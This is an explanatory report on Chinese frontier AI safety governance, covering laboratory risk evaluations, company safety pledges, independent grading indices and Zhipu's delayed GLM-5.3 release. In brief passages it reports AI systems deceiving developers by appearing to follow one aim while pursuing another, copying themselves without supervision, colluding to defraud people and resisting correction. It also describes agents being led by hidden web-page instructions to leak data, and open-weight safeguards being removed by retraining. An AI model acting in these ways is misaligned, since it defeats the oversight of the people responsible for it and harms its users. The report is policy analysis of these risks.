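| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow a developer's aim while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
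| Self-replication | Copying the model, its code and its software environment to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to defraud people | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The result is least reassuring for biology and chemistry, the areas that could lead most directly to mass death. The researchers wrote that claiming more would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Refusals are also weak protection in the open-weight models, because anyone who downloads a model can train them away.

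Newer models scored gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. By Zhou's own principle this was the wrong direction, since capabilities improved greatly over the same period.

Unlike most of CAICT's published results, the report names the models. But because the laboratory ran the tests, they are no evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba tested themselves. The laboratory left its own Shusheng models out of the 18, so the evaluation is good evidence that it can apply its framework to other developers' models, but no evidence that it holds its own releases to the same lines.

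Version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, followed in February 2026. It covers five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It does not cover biology or chemistry, where the first edition was least conclusive. The researchers made the cyberattack scenarios more complex and measured how well newly released models persuade each other. They also studied what they call "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools. For the first time, they proposed and tested ways to reduce the risks they measured.

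The mild results of 2025 are also out of date. Concordia AI launched the second version of its separate frontier risk monitor at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. That morning, more than 20 experts and officials attended a forum there on frontier AI and agent safety, where several safety reports were released, according to Sina Tech's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). By August, the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In May, the newsletter had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

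### The first company to take it up

Zhipu took up the framework in November 2026, sixteen months after the first version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 and adapts the rest for developers who publish their weights. Five of the eight contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Zhipu, which goes by Z.ai abroad.

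They had to adapt it because the original's main protections for a yellow-zone model do not cover downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. They also conclude that before releasing such a model, developers should deliberately retrain it for harm to test what a skilled attacker could get out of it. Ordinary users don't need that skill, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone.

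The protections then have to come earlier. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data looks like one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. But the model may still use dangerous information that a user supplies. Methods that try to make a finished model forget such material are much weaker. In one line of research that Tse and colleagues cite, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated them.

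The zones also work differently for open-weight models. The developer can publish the full weights of a green-zone model if its likely modified versions would also remain acceptable. For a yellow-zone model, the developer releases in stages, gives access only to approved researchers, or keeps the model on its own servers while it decides whether to release the weights. It suspends the release of a red-zone model. If a model turns out to be in the red zone after its weights are released, the developer cannot withdraw it, and other people have to deal with the consequences.

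Loss of control gets less attention here than in the original. Tse and colleagues keep the red line for it but leave it out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. This is open to doubt, since a company that finds its hosted model resisting correction can at least switch off its own servers, but not the copies that other people run.

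The document is limited evidence of company practice. Most of it is recommendations to developers in general, and Zhipu does not state in it which test results would stop one of its own releases or who in the company would decide. It does include Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example, so in that case the company acted before it helped write the guidance.

Influence on other companies is harder to establish. Zhou's page at Tsinghua, which lists the 2025 evaluation under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), says international AI safety institutions have adopted it, but does not name any institution or company. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy resembles a part of the Zhipu document where Tse and colleagues recommend heavier or lighter checks depending on how a model compares with the best closed models. Both may simply have drawn on the idea of "marginal risk", the danger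 a release adds beyond that of what people can already get. Researchers were applying this idea to open models by early 2024.

### Why the laboratory moved before the companies

The cost of testing does not explain the difference. Anyone could download 13 of the 18 models, and the laboratory measured their general abilities with free public software, some of it from the British AI safety institute. Alibaba, which developed six of the models tested, could have afforded a similar study.

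A bad safety result does much more harm to a company than to the laboratory. If a Qwen model lands in the yellow zone, the laboratory has a finding to publish, while Alibaba has a reason to delay a product and a headline that its competitors can use. Zhou told Fan and Jiang that committees chosen by young researchers decide the laboratory's directions, divide its resources and judge the results. He said staff can also get computing power for uncertain ideas without a long application, and that proving an idea does not work counts as a success. This is a director's flattering account of his own institution, but a laboratory run even partly in this way would find it easier to pay for safety tests than a company with a quarterly revenue target.

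The work was also useful to the state because it gave China something technical to show at international meetings and put no obligations on Chinese companies.

Public money alone does not explain the laboratory's safety research, since the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has government backing and has produced much less. Zhou's own priorities probably made a difference. Commercial companies can do such work too, and several American ones had published safety frameworks before July 2025. The laboratory's task was easier than theirs because it was judging models that others had to sell.

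### CnAISDA: a network for talking to foreigners

CnAISDA grew out of the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Several Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. Singer and colleagues trace the first public enthusiasm for one to a panel at the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2024. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed for the role, and some put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi announced his own network that June.

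The winning design was a coalition. Shortly before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* described a website only in English, with no clear sign of who led the group. CnAISDA then appeared in public in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It has eight founding institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
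- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry.

Unlike the other members, CCID has little connection with AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent economic development interests among members more concerned with safety.

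Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng are the best-known people behind the association, which has its address and telephone number at Tsinghua. In June 2025 it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

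The founding document called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also called for the international community to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. Fu took a friendlier view of open models in a newspaper article about the launch. She granted that they may be easier to misuse but argued, against Yoshua Bengio, that their openness helps people find problems, a position that suited Chinese developers well.

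Singer and colleagues think the experts' concern is genuine, but that the government backed them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions of frontier AI, including those outside the United Nations, and needed a body that could meet with the foreign institutes. A network met this need without making officials choose one institution over its rivals, and left them free to decide later how to regulate. It also imposed no binding requirements that might slow Chinese developers while economic growth was the priority.

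The lack of staff, the foreign launch and the English website all support this reading. But the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025 produced a call for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so the leadership had some interest in the dangers themselves. Singer and colleagues thought the CnAISDA group might have influenced this.

CnAISDA has no legal authority over companies, so it cannot require them to test a model, give it access to one or delay a release. Companies have repeated their safety pledges under its name, but they did so voluntarily. Any influence it has on them must come through its members, some of which have other roles in testing and standards.

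Singer and colleagues expected the July 2025 World AI Conference to give an early sign of the association's domestic influence. Concordia AI reported that the association hosted the conference's first plenary session devoted to AI safety. This was a sign of status but gave it no new power. A year later it was still mostly organising discussions. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), a notice from Xue's institute at Tsinghua, describes an event in Shanghai with more than 70 participants, including company representatives and foreign science officials. Yao warned there of misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his team's progress in automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xu Jia, a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained a "maturity model" for judging safety capability.

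### Zhou Bowen at the standards committee

On 20 March 2026, TC260, the national committee that writes China's main AI safety standards, set up a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, and made Zhou its chair. Until then, a group that also covered other new technologies, such as quantum computing, had done most of this work.

Unlike a scientist's statement, a standard can oblige companies to act. Many Chinese national standards are formally recommendations, but a regulator can make them binding in practice by using them to decide whether a service may launch. If WG9 wrote a standard that required testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and the Cyberspace Administration used it in the filing review, a developer would have to run those tests to offer its model to the Chinese public.

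Zhou shares control of the group with four vice-chairs. They come from the national computer emergency team, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the state's centre for evaluating information security, according to issue 26 of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results.

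The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more ordinary. They were:

- grading AI applications by security risk;
- assessing how mature an organisation's security capability is;
- AI services that imitate people;
- the safety of agents;
- guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

The items on agents and guardrails could cover frontier risks, but none of the six items mentions biological weapons or loss of control. The second item is very similar to the maturity model Xu Jia presented in July, which suggests the laboratory's research may contribute to the group's work.

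The companies have plenty of chances to influence the drafts. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that over 350 representatives of more than 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at WG9's second plenary meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. Zhou also took his case to the regulators. In the Cyberspace Administration's official magazine, he argued that China should stop treating AI safety as an afterthought, and complained that companies build their models first and add guardrails later. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) covered the article on 5 June, more than five months before Zhipu co-wrote its framework and six before DeepSeek published its policy.

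## The companies' safety pledges and how far they were kept

The industry Zhou was complaining about had already promised to do better. Zhipu signed the international Seoul safety pledge in May 2024, and that December it signed a domestic one along with sixteen other Chinese companies. The pledges covered safety teams, testing and publication. Zhipu's promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 was the easiest to check, and Zhipu missed the date. By June 2026, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published a framework. DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul pledge, was the first of the three to publish rules for its own releases.

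### Seoul, May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. They promised to decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous, and to plan what they would do if a model reached that point. They also promised to red-team their models, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to make people inside the company responsible for safety. Each company was to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

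Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, because a pledge about frontier models would be worth much less without the second most important country. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) warns against assuming that the companies that didn't sign had no interest. At least one more Chinese company seems to have joined later, since AI Frontiers mentions more than one Chinese signatory.

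The pledge was voluntary, so a company that broke it faced embarrassment but no fine. Outsiders could hardly judge whether a signatory had tested its models properly, but they could check its website for a safety framework.

### The Chinese industry pledge, December 2024

The second pledge came from the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT, the ministry's research institute, announced the pledge. Singer compares the two texts and finds that some of the wording is identical.

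| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Organisational structures to keep frontier models safe | Resources for dedicated safety teams, with no minimum |
| Testing | Red-teaming | Red-teaming |
| Publication | Openness about abilities and limits; a safety framework | Openness about abilities, limits and risks |
| Red lines | Set thresholds for dangerous abilities and plan the response | No comparable emphasis |
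| Open-source models | No specific clause | Suitable safety measures for open-source projects |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed security requirements |

Singer thinks the AIIA pledge was modeled on the Seoul commitments. He says China often starts a domestic version of an international project before joining the international one, so that the idea has Chinese roots. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley summit declaration in November 2023. He suggested that the AIIA pledge could foreshadow more Chinese companies signing the Seoul commitments, perhaps in Paris.

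He suggests, plausibly, that the Chinese pledge puts so little weight on red lines because the government wanted AI to help the economy and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, did not want to appear to be overregulating again. But this makes the pledge much easier to keep, because a company that signed only this one had not clearly promised to say what would make it stop. DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore did not break the AIIA pledge merely by having no safety framework, but Zhipu, which signed both pledges, did break its word.

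The ministry's involvement gives the pledge more weight than its wording suggests. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote an earlier industry pledge, and these became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might reasonably have read the 2024 text as an early draft of regulation, which would be a good reason to sign it and stay on good terms with the ministry, but not necessarily to publish anything for outsiders.

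### Shanghai, July 2025, and the agent pledge of 2026

Companies repeated the AIIA commitments at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under the name of CnAISDA. The new version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation. DeepSeek and some other important signatories were absent, according to AI Frontiers.

It is unclear why DeepSeek did not sign the second round. The reason may have been mundane, and its absence did not cancel its December pledge. But its R1 model had made it internationally famous that January, so the second round lacked the Chinese developer that foreign observers were watching most closely. The new version also did little to make the promises easier to check, since CnAISDA had no authority over the companies.

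In early February 2026, thirteen companies signed further commitments, again under the AIIA, on the safety of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. AI Safety in China gives the number of signatories but not their names or what they promised about teams, tests or publication. More companies signed in 2024, but the 2026 commitments covered a narrower subject and the signatories may have been different, so the lower number doesn't show that companies were losing interest.

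Agents soon became a much more pressing subject. An agent called OpenClaw spread through China so quickly that the national computer emergency team warned about it in mid-March. The team was concerned about malicious plug-ins, the agent misunderstanding requests, and hidden instructions on web pages that trick it into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which became a hit on social media. The AIIA focused on the cloud companies that host such agents, collecting good practice from them and running security tests.

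These are mostly familiar computer-security problems. An agent acting against its user's wishes could also be an early form of loss of control, but a company can fix the leaks and plug-ins without testing for that.

### Which companies published a framework

Zhipu had no safety framework when the Paris deadline passed in February 2025, and later that year no Chinese signatory had kept the Seoul promise. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its Summer 2026 index until 3 June 2026 and found no published framework at Zhipu, Alibaba's cloud business or DeepSeek.

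Zhipu helped Concordia AI write risk guidance for open-weight models in November 2026, twenty-one months after the deadline for the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. This was the closest Zhipu came to keeping that promise, but the guidance is general and does not bind Zhipu itself, so the promise was still unmet by the usual meaning of a company safety framework.

On 3 December 2026, almost two years after the AIIA pledge, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own safety policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) covers the policy's conditions for opening weights. These go well beyond the pledge, which called only for suitable measures on open-source projects.

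The Chinese pledge lacked red lines, but DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, according to ChinaTechNews. This is fairly direct evidence that a document from a scientist's laboratory helped shape a company's written rule. It doesn't show that the laboratory persuaded DeepSeek to have a rule at all, since a company that had decided to write one for other reasons would naturally look for a Chinese text to borrow from.

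### The state tester that could have checked

CAICT is the body best placed to hold the seventeen companies to their pledges, because it includes the AIIA and already tests the signatories' models. Its July 2025 evaluation covered nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. But most of the results are anonymous, so readers usually can't match a bad result to a signatory.

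In February 2026 the institute added a frontier section to its safety benchmark to test for deception, loss of control, self-awareness in models and misuse in dangerous fields. The benchmark had previously covered content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. AI Safety in China calls this the most comprehensive overhaul so far.

CAICT published much narrower evaluations than it had planned. Those published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 were about agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, with no clear date for the rest.

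CAICT knows which model is which, so officials may be able to pressure a company in private, but outsiders can't see whether they do.

### Safety results for 3.6% of 857 releases

In October 2026, Reuters reported on a count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian firm, of published safety results for 857 model releases. China Economic Review explains that the researchers could match a published result to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%, including results published after launch. Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had a result at or before launch. The widely reported 3.6% is often slightly misread as the share of releases accompanied by a safety report, as in Thorbecke's Bloomberg column of 1 December 2026.

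The other 22 results came out after people could use the model. This delay is a more serious problem with open weights, which the company cannot recall, than with a hosted chatbot, whose owner can still add a filter.

All nine developers in the count are Chinese, so the figure cannot show on its own that Chinese developers publish less than American or European ones. A fair comparison would require counting foreign releases in the same way, including the small and forgotten ones.

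The figure is also a poor measure of whether companies kept their pledges. The period starts in 2021, more than three years before Seoul, so it includes releases from before the companies made their pledges. Minor variants count as much as flagship models, which could make a company look worse than its record on its most dangerous models. The published summary of the count also does not separate tests for offensive language from tests for help with biological weapons, which could make a company look better than it should.

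Even if all 31 results came after the AIIA pledge of December 2024, the companies published little. The nine developers would have averaged between three and four results each in twenty-one months, across all safety subjects. The count ended on 15 September 2026, so it leaves out Tencent's system card and the other steps companies took that autumn.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index compares nine Chinese and foreign AI developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came mainly from public documents, but also from news reports, outside test results and a survey of the companies. Seven independent experts gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew about. They graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged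 the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall grade.

Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who worries about catastrophic AI risk, was one of the seven people who graded Chinese companies, though the institute keeps each grader's scores confidential.

| Company | Overall | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
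| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Compared with the previous index, in December 2025, Zhipu fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. These grades predate the autumn changes and are probably too low for what some of the companies do now.

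Risk assessment is the area closest to the promise to test models. In this area, the institute looks for tests of dangerous abilities, a clear account of how hard testers tried to bring those abilities out, trials of whether AI makes people better at causing harm, and outside experts with real access before release. All three Chinese companies got an F, which could mean that a company did no such testing or that it did some but didn't disclose it.

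The experts did praise Zhipu for being more open than the other Chinese companies and for having protections for models that its own staff use. They also praised Alibaba for being more open than the other Chinese companies about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for having safety staff in the Qwen team and the group's security department. The presence of these staff is some evidence that Alibaba staffed the work as it had promised in 2024, though it does not show how many of them work on catastrophic risk. The institute urged all three companies to publish a policy for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell outsiders that a company has ignored its own rules.

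### Do these measures only reward publication?

A Chinese developer could object that both the index and the SemiAnalysis count measure how much a company writes about safety. A company that tests carefully but publishes little would score lower than one that publishes a long safety document and ignores it. The institute concedes part of this, saying that it relies mainly on public information and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

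The grades for current harms give the objection some support, because they depend more on how models behave in tests designed by outsiders and less on company promises. Zhipu and Alibaba did better in this area than in any other. Both got a C-, just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta. Judged on their models' behaviour, the two companies look much more ordinary than their overall grades suggest.

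But the tests in that area mostly cover everyday safety, such as fairness, honesty and refusing harmful requests. The institute itself wants readers to treat good results on them as a minimum. A model can pass many of them and still help a determined attacker, so the objection is stronger for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones.

A company's rank in the index depends on more than whether it has a safety framework. xAI had published one by June 2026 and still ranked below Zhipu and Alibaba, which had none. The experts saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure for changing a release when a model crossed one of the company's thresholds.

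The companies could also describe unpublished work in a survey that the institute sent to each of them in April 2026. Its 35 questions included some on safety teams and outside testing. Zhipu answered, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute publishes the answers, so companies had a reason to leave out any results they considered dangerous to reveal, but this hardly explains why a company would not say whether it has a safety team.

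Bias against the Chinese regulatory system is a more serious worry, because Chinese regulation covers some matters that American companies handle through their own published policies. The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving its experts a guide to Chinese rules. In its December 2025 report, the institute says that binding requirements to label AI content and report incidents gave Chinese firms stronger accountability than Western ones on some indicators. By the summer, the experts thought that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected this regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. If so, the index gave the companies credit for obeying the law, and they would probably have received lower grades on a stricter measure of voluntary effort.

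The objection is weakest when applied to the pledges, because the companies promised openness as well as testing. A developer that red-teams a model but hides the results has kept only one of those promises. Publishing the results is especially important when the weights are open, because a hospital or start-up that builds on a downloaded model has to provide its own protections and needs to know what the developer found.

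Outsiders can test a model whether or not its developer has published anything. Concordia AI's risk monitor weighs a model's dangerous abilities against its safety scores, so a more capable model with no better safeguards counts as a greater risk. The monitor's indices had risen severalfold by August 2026. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory linked to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early, measurable signs of abilities that could lead to loss of human control.

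These results do not support the idea that Chinese companies had solved the problem without publishing their work. The companies were presumably doing some unpublished safety work, since Concordia AI noted in May that their safeguards against misuse had improved. But a lack of published reports does not explain why safety against loss of control stagnated.

### How far foreign signatories fell short

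Several Western companies have broken the Seoul commitments or done only the minimum. AI Frontiers describes global compliance as patchy. Mistral, a French developer that also signed in Seoul, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, below all three Chinese companies. The experts' first recommendation to Mistral was to publish a full framework, and they said its leaders consistently played down frontier risk. Zhipu was late, but at least one other signatory also lacked a framework in 2026.

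Unlike the Chinese companies, the American companies in the index published frameworks, though some of these lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's own safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, the experts could not tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. No company received a grade above D+ for its preparation against existential risk, and Meta, xAI and Mistral got the same F as the three Chinese companies.

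Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also softened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. DeepSeek's tiers have a similar weakness because they move with its rivals' releases.

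## Zhipu: a company founded by Tsinghua scientists

Zhipu's missed deadline is surprising because its chief executive, Zhang Peng, and chief scientist, Tang Jie, had both signed statements with the scientists who wanted such rules. Tang is also a professor at Tsinghua, where Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue work. These personal ties were not enough to make Zhipu act early. Its first clear change of plan came in August 2026, when it held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for up to two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. A month later, it was planning to spend most of a very large funding round on AI that improves itself.

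### Tsinghua ties

Tang and his colleagues founded Zhipu in 2019 to work towards AGI in China. In 2022 they published the weights of GLM-130B, their first model on the scale of 100 billion parameters. By 2024 Zhipu had the highest revenue of any independent Chinese developer of general-purpose models.

Tang has real power at Zhipu. He belongs to a group of shareholders who agreed to act together and held about 33% of the company's shares before it went public. Unlike Yao, he can argue as an owner for more spending on safety. According to a profile in the Greek newspaper To Vima, he also taught Yang Zhilin, who now runs the competitor Moonshot, and nominated him for Tsinghua's top academic award.

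The university and the company still work together in public. On 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading, they co-hosted the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. Tang and Yang gave keynotes, as did senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) names relations with the United States, open and closed models, business models and the direction of AI as the main topics, and does not include safety among them.

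Zhipu's leaders almost certainly know about the scientists' requests, but Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue do not gain any say over the company's budget by sharing an employer with those leaders.

### What Zhipu told investors

Zhipu raised more than HK$4.3 billion ($552 million) before costs when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its spending, staff and risks, including details it might never include in a voluntary safety report. In February, Concordia AI welcomed the listing documents of Zhipu and its rival MiniMax in *AI Safety in China #25* as a new way to see how major Chinese developers talk about safety.

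The summary of Zhipu's prospectus contains little about catastrophic risk. It lists twelve major risks to the business, including competition, dependence on other companies' computers and the cost of future AI regulation, but not misuse of the models or loss of control. It mentions AGI, but the risk to investors is that AGI may never arrive. Tang had earlier signed a document in Venice about what might happen if AGI were developed.

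A prospectus is meant to warn investors about risks to their money, so a short list of business risks does not prove that Zhipu's founders had forgotten about catastrophic AI risk. Zhipu had 657 people in research and development in June 2025, but the prospectus summary does not give the number who worked on safety. It lists safety, scope and performance among the things on which the company competes. Zhipu also pays outside suppliers for "large model evaluation services", which could include safety tests or could just measure how well the models write code.

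In 2024, Zhipu earned 84.5% of its revenue from models it installed on customers' own hardware, where it presumably has less chance to notice abuse than on its own servers. This is a milder version of the problem with open weights, and it makes early testing more important.

Zhipu lost 2.958 billion yuan in 2024. MiniMax reported a net loss of $465.2 million for 2024 and $512.0 million for the first nine months of 2025, and expected its expenses to keep growing. Both companies had to persuade investors that heavy spending would eventually lead to profits, and a large safety budget would probably have been difficult to justify to them.

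### A tenth of the research budget

Zhang Ya-Qin proposed that 10% of capital should go to AI safety. Zhipu spent 2,195.4 million yuan on research and development in 2024, and a tenth of that is 219.5 million yuan, or about $30 million. Because Zhang spoke of capital rather than research spending, the table also includes Zhipu's funding.

| Basis | Total | A tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development, 2023 | 528.9 million yuan | 52.9 million yuan |
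| Research and development, 2024 | 2,195.4 million yuan | 219.5 million yuan |
| Research and development, first half of 2025 | 1,594.7 million yuan | 159.5 million yuan |
| Investment before the listing | Over 8,360 million yuan | Over 836 million yuan |
| Listing, January 2026, before costs | Over HK$4.3 billion | Over HK$430 million |
| New funding, September 2026 | 33.5 billion yuan | 3.35 billion yuan |

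Zhipu's summary accounts report research and development as a single line and disclose no safety spending to compare with these sums. The plan for the money raised in its listing has no safety item either. About 70% goes to research on general-purpose models, and about 10% each to the company's model platform, to partnerships and investments, and to working capital. Some of the research money may well pay for safety work, but an investor could not tell whether the amount is 200 million yuan or two million.

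Zhipu could have afforded to spend a tenth of its 2024 research budget on safety, although investors had provided the money for building better models. A tenth was 219.5 million yuan, equal to 70% of the company's revenue that year. But the research budget had more than quadrupled since 2023, so the remaining nine tenths would still have been 3.7 times the whole 2023 budget.

Lee Kai-Fu's alternative, a fifth of researchers, would have meant about 131 people.

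### Safety research in the 2026 plans

Tang gave safety a more visible place in July 2026. In a letter to staff he announced a plan called "Touch High", which put AGI research ahead of short-term sales. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines “Touch High” plan for AGI research* (2026) lists its four technical priorities:

- long tasks that take many steps;
- autonomous agent systems;
- fully self-training models;
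- "extreme safety governance".

The letter also named mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal logic behind a model's decisions, as a major direction for safety research. This matters for loss of control because a developer who could read a model's reasoning directly would not have to trust its answers. However, the letter is only preliminary evidence for the staffing test, since TechNode's report gives no team size, budget or date.

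Zhipu also had no written rule for its own releases that summer, and the guidance it wrote with Concordia AI in November did not include one.

Zhipu has published detailed test results for hacking, a dangerous ability, but presents them as an achievement. Its model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), the page that accompanies the downloadable weights, includes three hacking benchmarks. The table compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with two leading American models of the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

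| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known security flaws, % of 1,507 tasks | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitGym | Turning flaws into working attacks, tasks solved out of 869 with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | Developing attacks on real flaws, average score over 41 tasks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

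The two generations differ much more at building attacks than at finding flaws. Building attacks is the more worrying skill, since an attacker still has to exploit a flaw after finding it. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that Zhipu adjusted the six-hour limit on ExploitGym for each model's speed, so the six hours are not clock time.

These scores are for a named danger and a named model, so they partly meet the third test. But the card doesn't report how often GLM-5.3 refuses a criminal's request, how easily someone can remove its safeguards, or whether it helps with biological weapons.

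CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models, had already examined some of this in the previous model, GLM-5.2. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help an agent develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI works for a rival government, but its mixed findings don't read like an attack on a competitor. They suggest that Zhipu had put some effort into safeguards, which still had weaknesses in two of the areas that matter most for catastrophic risk.

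### The delayed weights of GLM-5.3

Tang knew that governments worried about models that were good at hacking. The White House had responded to one, Anthropic's Mythos, with what amounted to a licensing system for frontier models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June 2026 Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would match Mythos before the end of the year.

On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks. It said it wanted time to test the model and strengthen the controls because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Meanwhile, a tiered programme gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) also says the delay was for additional safety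 evaluation.

The weights came out on 25 August by noze's account, three days before the company's own deadline. That would make the delay eleven days.

Zhipu's explanation of how GLM-5.3 became so good at hacking is a little misleading. The model card calls the ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as Zhipu scaled up the later stages of training. But Axios reports that Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Zhipu may have underestimated the result of this training, but the skill was not an accident, and the company could have limited it earlier by giving the model less practice.

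The delay passes the fourth test. Zhipu changed the order of a release, citing a specific danger, and accepted a wait even though a rival could publish a better model at any time. It did this before other Chinese companies took their safety steps that autumn.

Still, the change was small. Zhipu announced the delay's end date at the start, before it could have known what the extra tests would find. If it had been deciding whether to release the weights at all, it would have had to leave the date open or say which result would extend the delay. The review looks more like preparation for a release that Zhipu had already decided on. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use their strongest hacking models.

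A fixed delay can still help defenders, because trusted partners who get the model first can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Zhipu says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the widely used Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the total are critical or high in severity. It also offered free scans to people who maintain open-source software. But two weeks is a short head start, because organisations often take longer than that to install a finished repair.

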